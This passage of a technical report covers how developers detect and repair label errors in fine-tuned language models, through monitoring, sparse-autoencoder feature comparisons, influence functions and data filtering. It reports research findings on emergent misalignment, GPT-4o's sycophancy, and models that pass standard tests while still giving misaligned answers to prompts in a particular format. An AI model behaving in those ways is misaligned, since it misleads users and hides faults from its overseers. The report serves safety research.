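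User reports also exposed three faults in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in spring 2026. One was an instruction to keep replies short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Broader evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after release, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It now plans waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. Neither episode involved training labels, and programmers quickly notice code that doesn't work, whereas customers who get wrong refund advice may not notice for weeks.

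Expert review depends less on users' knowledge. If the model is wrong 95% of the time on the damaged subject, an expert who reads 100 random answers a day will see about seven wrong answers on that subject in a week. These will be mixed in with about 35 ordinary mistakes, so the expert has to record the subject of each mistake. The best documented case is GPT-4o's sycophancy, which expert testers partly sensed before release. OpenAI has since promised to add a trial phase for volunteer users.

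In the closest published case to a label error found through monitoring, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins unusually often from GPT-5.1 onwards. *Where the goblins came from* reports that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which makes a mention about 78 times as likely in a Nerdy response as in any other. That difference led OpenAI to a reward used in training the personality, which had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. The habit had also spread to other styles, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and OpenAI removed the reward. Comparing slices worked well here partly because the word "goblin" is easy to count. A false visa rule would be harder to find this way because no single word marks it.

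Some predictions can be checked against later outcomes. A bank can store each prediction with the model's version and compare it with what happened to the loan a year later. If the model predicted that 4% of 500 loans in one group would fail, the bank should see 20 failures, give or take 4, so 35 would be a clear warning. To learn about applicants it would normally refuse, the bank has to approve a few of them at random. Published cases in which delayed outcomes exposed label errors in a fine-tuned language model are hard to find.

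The developer should decide before release what would trigger a rollback, because there is less pressure then to explain away a bad result. For the service above, the triggers might be a loss on the reference set that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, a significant fall in any slice that affects health or money, or three expert-confirmed errors of the same kind in a week. The old model has to stay available so that the developer can switch back quickly. Monitoring the model's internal activity may give an earlier warning, but it is harder to interpret.

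### Slices nobody defined

None of these tests can show that a model has no errors in slices nobody defined. With 100 products, 10 languages and 5 kinds of request, there are 5,000 combinations, and testing each with 15 questions would take 75,000 reference answers. The damaged slice may also depend on something no one recorded, such as whether the customer paid with a gift card.

Testing on a random sample of questions is likely to reveal a large group that the fine-tuned model answers worse than before, but it can miss a small one. If the model still gets right every question that the starting model got right in a random sample of 300, it has probably got worse on less than 1% of questions. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day could still give almost 100 new wrong answers daily, all to the same small group of customers.

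## Tracing a fault to its training examples and repairing the model

A test can show that a fine-tuned model gives wrong refund advice, but it can't identify the training examples that caused the fault. A developer with good records can search for the cause batch by batch. Without them, they have to look for evidence in the model itself, either in how fine-tuning changed its internal activity or in how each example affects its parameters.

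### Comparing the model's internals before and after

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token of text. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents concepts as overlapping patterns across the whole list. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list by combining a few patterns from a very large set. Researchers call these patterns features and work out what each one represents by reading the text on which it is most active.

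In their study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. At most 64 features could be active for any one token. They gave the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased. They identified the "toxic persona" feature by strengthening each of the top 1,000 features in the original model. Its increase in activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

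The feature also gave an early warning when the researchers mixed correct examples with insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. When 5% of the examples (300) were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, but the models scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 test prompts. This makes sense because average activity over many tokens can reveal a small shift, while the test counts only clearly misaligned answers.

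Wang and colleagues caution that this was a relatively simple case. They already knew what the fault was, had prompts that brought it out, and could use a model to recognise it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the fault was likely to be among the largest internal changes. Longer fine-tuning on many subjects would change many more features and might alter the model so much that the autoencoder no longer described it well.

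They also tried ranking the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three features related to sarcasm were also in the top 100. An investigator could read through 100 features but would still have to recognise which ones mattered.

A more serious limitation for ordinary label errors is that the feature tracks malice, not falsehood. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less factually accurate. The feature was also barely active after training on human-written wrong answers. A model that has learned an outdated refund policy might show no increase in the feature's activity, so low activity is not evidence that the labels are right.

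### Influence functions

Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. One of its main tools is the influence function, which estimates how the behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ with the lowest average loss, and that example z then gets a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum the gradient must again be zero:

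∇(average loss) + ε∇L(z) = 0,

where L(z) is the loss on z. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The parameters therefore move by −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of extra weight. If f(θ) measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a wrong answer, the chain rule gives

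influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive score means that giving the example more weight would strengthen the behaviour. Deleting one of N examples corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −1/N times the influence.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the refund period it states in days, and its loss on a label y is ½(θ − y)². Of 100 labels, 80 give the correct period of 14 days and 20 give an outdated one of 30. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean label, 17.2. H and the gradient of f = θ are both 1, so each wrong label has an influence of −(17.2 − 30) = +12.8, and each correct one has an influence of −3.2.

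The formula predicts that deleting one wrong label will lower θ by 0.128, and the true fall is 0.129. If all 20 are deleted, it predicts a fall of 2.56, but the true fall is 3.2. The formula is less accurate for a large group of examples than for one, and developers usually want to remove a large group.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 quintillion entries. A method called EK-FAC makes the calculation feasible by treating layers separately and approximating each layer's part of H with much smaller matrices. A cheaper method leaves H out and compares the directions of the gradients:

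similarity = −∇f · ∇L(z) / (|∇f| × |∇L(z)|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the parameter change that would strengthen the behaviour and the one that training on z would make. It is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the gradients' lengths stops a few examples with large gradients from dominating the ranking.

These scores are only predictions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a test of them, the linear datamodeling score, in which researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and check whether the scores predict the resulting models' outputs.

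A more direct check is to delete the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and compare the result with deleting the same number at random.

### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, a September 2026 study by the research group EleutherAI, used this more direct check. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. About 45% of its answers to the 44 misalignment prompts were then misaligned. They scored each training example by its estimated influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of the data and retrained. They trained 12 models for each kind of removal, varying the random seed and the order of the data, so that chance differences between runs would largely average out.

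For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that classifies requests and answers as harmful or safe.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

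All 5,900 answers were bad advice, but deleting 1,180 of them could still make the model worse, because removing the milder answers left it to learn from a more extreme set. The least influential answers were often merely unhelpful. One recommended a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced training. One of the most influential answers advised explaining a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency.

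This fits the persona explanation, in which an absurd answer affects general behaviour more than a mistake a competent person might make. But when a language model rated the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and similar qualities, its ratings correlated only moderately with influence and were less useful for choosing training data. The researchers could identify influential examples but not fully explain their influence.

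The scores were informative across the whole range. When the researchers divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained on one group at a time, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. Even so, removing the most influential fifth of the full dataset fell far short of repairing the model, leaving about 40% of answers misaligned.

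### When a better classifier is a worse filter

The researchers also trained a model on an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. About 4% of the examples in EK-FAC's highest-ranked fifth were good advice, while all of those in WildGuard's were bad. Even so, removing EK-FAC's top fifth reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's.

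Both results can hold because AUC measures only how well a method separates good examples from bad ones. It doesn't measure whether the method can tell which bad examples do the most damage. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 examples are bad. Of these, 100 contribute 5 units of harm each and the other 400 contribute half a unit, for a total of 700. A developer can remove 200 examples:

| Method | Severe examples removed | Mild examples removed | Good examples removed | Harm removed |
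|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier that ignores severity | 40 | 160 | 0 | 280 of 700 |
| Influence score with some mistakes | 80 | 112 | 8 | 456 of 700 |

If the developer could remove 500 examples, using the classifier to choose them would catch every bad one and eliminate all the harm. Influence scores are therefore most useful when a developer can remove or recheck only some of the bad examples.

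An experiment by Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, shows that classification has an advantage when the developer can remove more examples. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned another version of OLMo 3 7B on the mixture, and used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining. The probe in the table is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity. The activation method compares how fine-tuning changed that activity on the training examples and on the test questions.

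| Method | Share of bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

A model judge that simply read each example did best, and EK-FAC was barely better than chance. The activation method removed slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, so the choice of examples to remove mattered here too. The results probably also differ from EleutherAI's because the two teams used different data and calculated influence differently.

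A developer can't safely calculate influence scores on one model and use them for another. In EleutherAI's study, scores from two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering with another model's scores usually still helped, but less than filtering with the model's own.

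The formula suggests why, since both gradients and the Hessian depend on the model's parameters. An answer that is very unlikely under one model may therefore barely change another that already assigns it a high probability. Results did not consistently agree more between models from the same family, so using a small model to choose data for a larger one in that family is also risky.

### Faults with no small group of causes

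Some behaviours don't come from a small set of examples. Rosser and Lee also studied seven habits that appeared when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 ordinary examples, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that ranked highest for this habit did not reduce it, whichever attribution method they used, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained that kind of phrase. Of the seven habits, targeted removal clearly reduced only the refusal of harmful requests.

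Most of the habits also appeared after training only on programming problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the starting model had already learned many of them as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations could bring them out. A developer should therefore check whether a suitable prompt produces the fault in the starting model before searching the new labels for its cause.

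Luo and colleagues found that examples with high influence scores could be poor candidates for deletion. They wanted four open models to admit more often that a question had no known answer. Deleting the 2.5% of training examples that seemed most harmful to this behaviour had weak and inconsistent effects. Influence functions estimate how a finished model would change if a training example were given slightly more or less weight, whereas deleting examples changes the whole course of training.

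Rewriting the answers to the selected examples had a much larger and more lasting effect, and worked better than rewriting random ones. However, the new answers directly demonstrated the behaviour the researchers wanted, so rewriting did more than remove a bad influence. In a similar experiment on harmful requests, rewriting also made a model worse at handling harmless requests that sound dangerous, with its score on a test of these falling from 51.6% to as low as 25.2%.

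### Correcting labels and retraining

The cleanest repair is to correct the labels and fine-tune the starting model again, because the new model then never trains on the errors the developer found. Where the right answer is known, correcting a label is usually better than deleting the example. Suppose the developer of the complaints dataset finds 40 of the 80 flipped labels among one product's 100. If the developer deletes those 40 examples, 40 of the remaining 60 labels are wrong, and by the mixing formula the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.35. If the developer corrects them instead, 40 of the 100 labels are wrong, and the probability rises to 0.59, which makes the right answer the model's top answer again.

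Retraining does not fix errors that nobody has found, because they remain in the training data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes this point about corrective unlearning, the attempt to remove the effects of bad data from a trained model. A retrained model is therefore not always the ideal result, though researchers often treat it as one.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a rare test of tracing a fault that nobody had planted. Preference training had made the open model OLMo 2 7B more likely to fulfil harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, though it still refused them without one. To trace the fault, the researchers recorded how the model's internal activity differed between a harmful reply and a refusal. They then looked for preference pairs whose chosen and rejected replies produced the same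 difference.

In the highest-ranking pairs, the chosen reply typically fulfilled a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused it. The researchers tried three changes to the 378,000 pairs, each time repeating the preference training from the model as it was just before that stage:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranking pairs | 63% |
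| Swap the chosen and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out replies from 4 of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Once the probe existed, using it to rank the pairs cost about $30, compared with about $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a model judge. The probe gave the best results of the three when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better for the smallest removals. Leaving out the replies from four source models worked best of all, which was possible only because the dataset recorded where each reply came from.

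Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. This is plausible, but swapping would have made the model refuse more often even if the original labels had been deliberate choices. In one of the five highest-ranking pairs, a poem mocking a public figure's appearance was labelled as better than a refusal, and a developer with a more permissive policy might have wanted that. Reviewers would have to compare the pairs with the intended policy to tell which labels were errors. Swapping also slightly reduced the model's mathematics score, whereas deleting the pairs did not.

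### Further training on correct data

Training the faulty model further on correct examples can be quicker. Wang and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of its answers to the standard prompts were misaligned, and this was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

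These figures make the repair look more complete than it was. On a broader set of prompts, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above normal levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature was still more active than before the original fault. Health advice had apparently suppressed the general misbehaviour without fully correcting the programming errors that caused it.

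Further training can also hide a fault from the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. The models could pass the standard misalignment tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string, a format that resembled the original training data.

*Forget or Fine-tune?* (de Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared several such repairs with full retraining for image classifiers. When the label errors depended only on the class, brief training on the correctly labelled images came very close to retraining. When they depended on the individual image, adding the mislabelled images with random new labels worked better, as this helped to break the learned link between the image and the wrong label. On one dataset with half its labels wrong, this method came within about three percentage points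 of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10.

The researchers had added these errors themselves, so they knew which labels were wrong. The savings would also often be smaller for a fine-tuned language model. Retraining an image classifier means starting from scratch, whereas a developer who has kept the model from before fine-tuning only needs to repeat the fine-tuning. A small supervised run usually takes so little compute that repeating it is the better choice, but a long reinforcement learning run is harder to repeat.

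A learned wrong fact is particularly likely to survive general further training. Suppose, as in the persona calculation, that a model is a mixture of a careful and a careless persona, and that fine-tuning has raised the careless one's weight to 0.3. Both personas have also learned the false claim that international students in Australia can join Medicare, and each repeats it with probability 0.9. Training on correct answers about other subjects reduces the careless persona's weight to 0.01, and the malicious answers almost disappear. The probability of the false claim is still

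0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9.

Nothing in the new data contradicts the false claim, so training on that data does little to lower the claim's probability. The new examples have to include the correct rule, preferably in many wordings, because a model that learns one corrected answer may still repeat the false claim when a student phrases the question differently or asks for help planning a budget.
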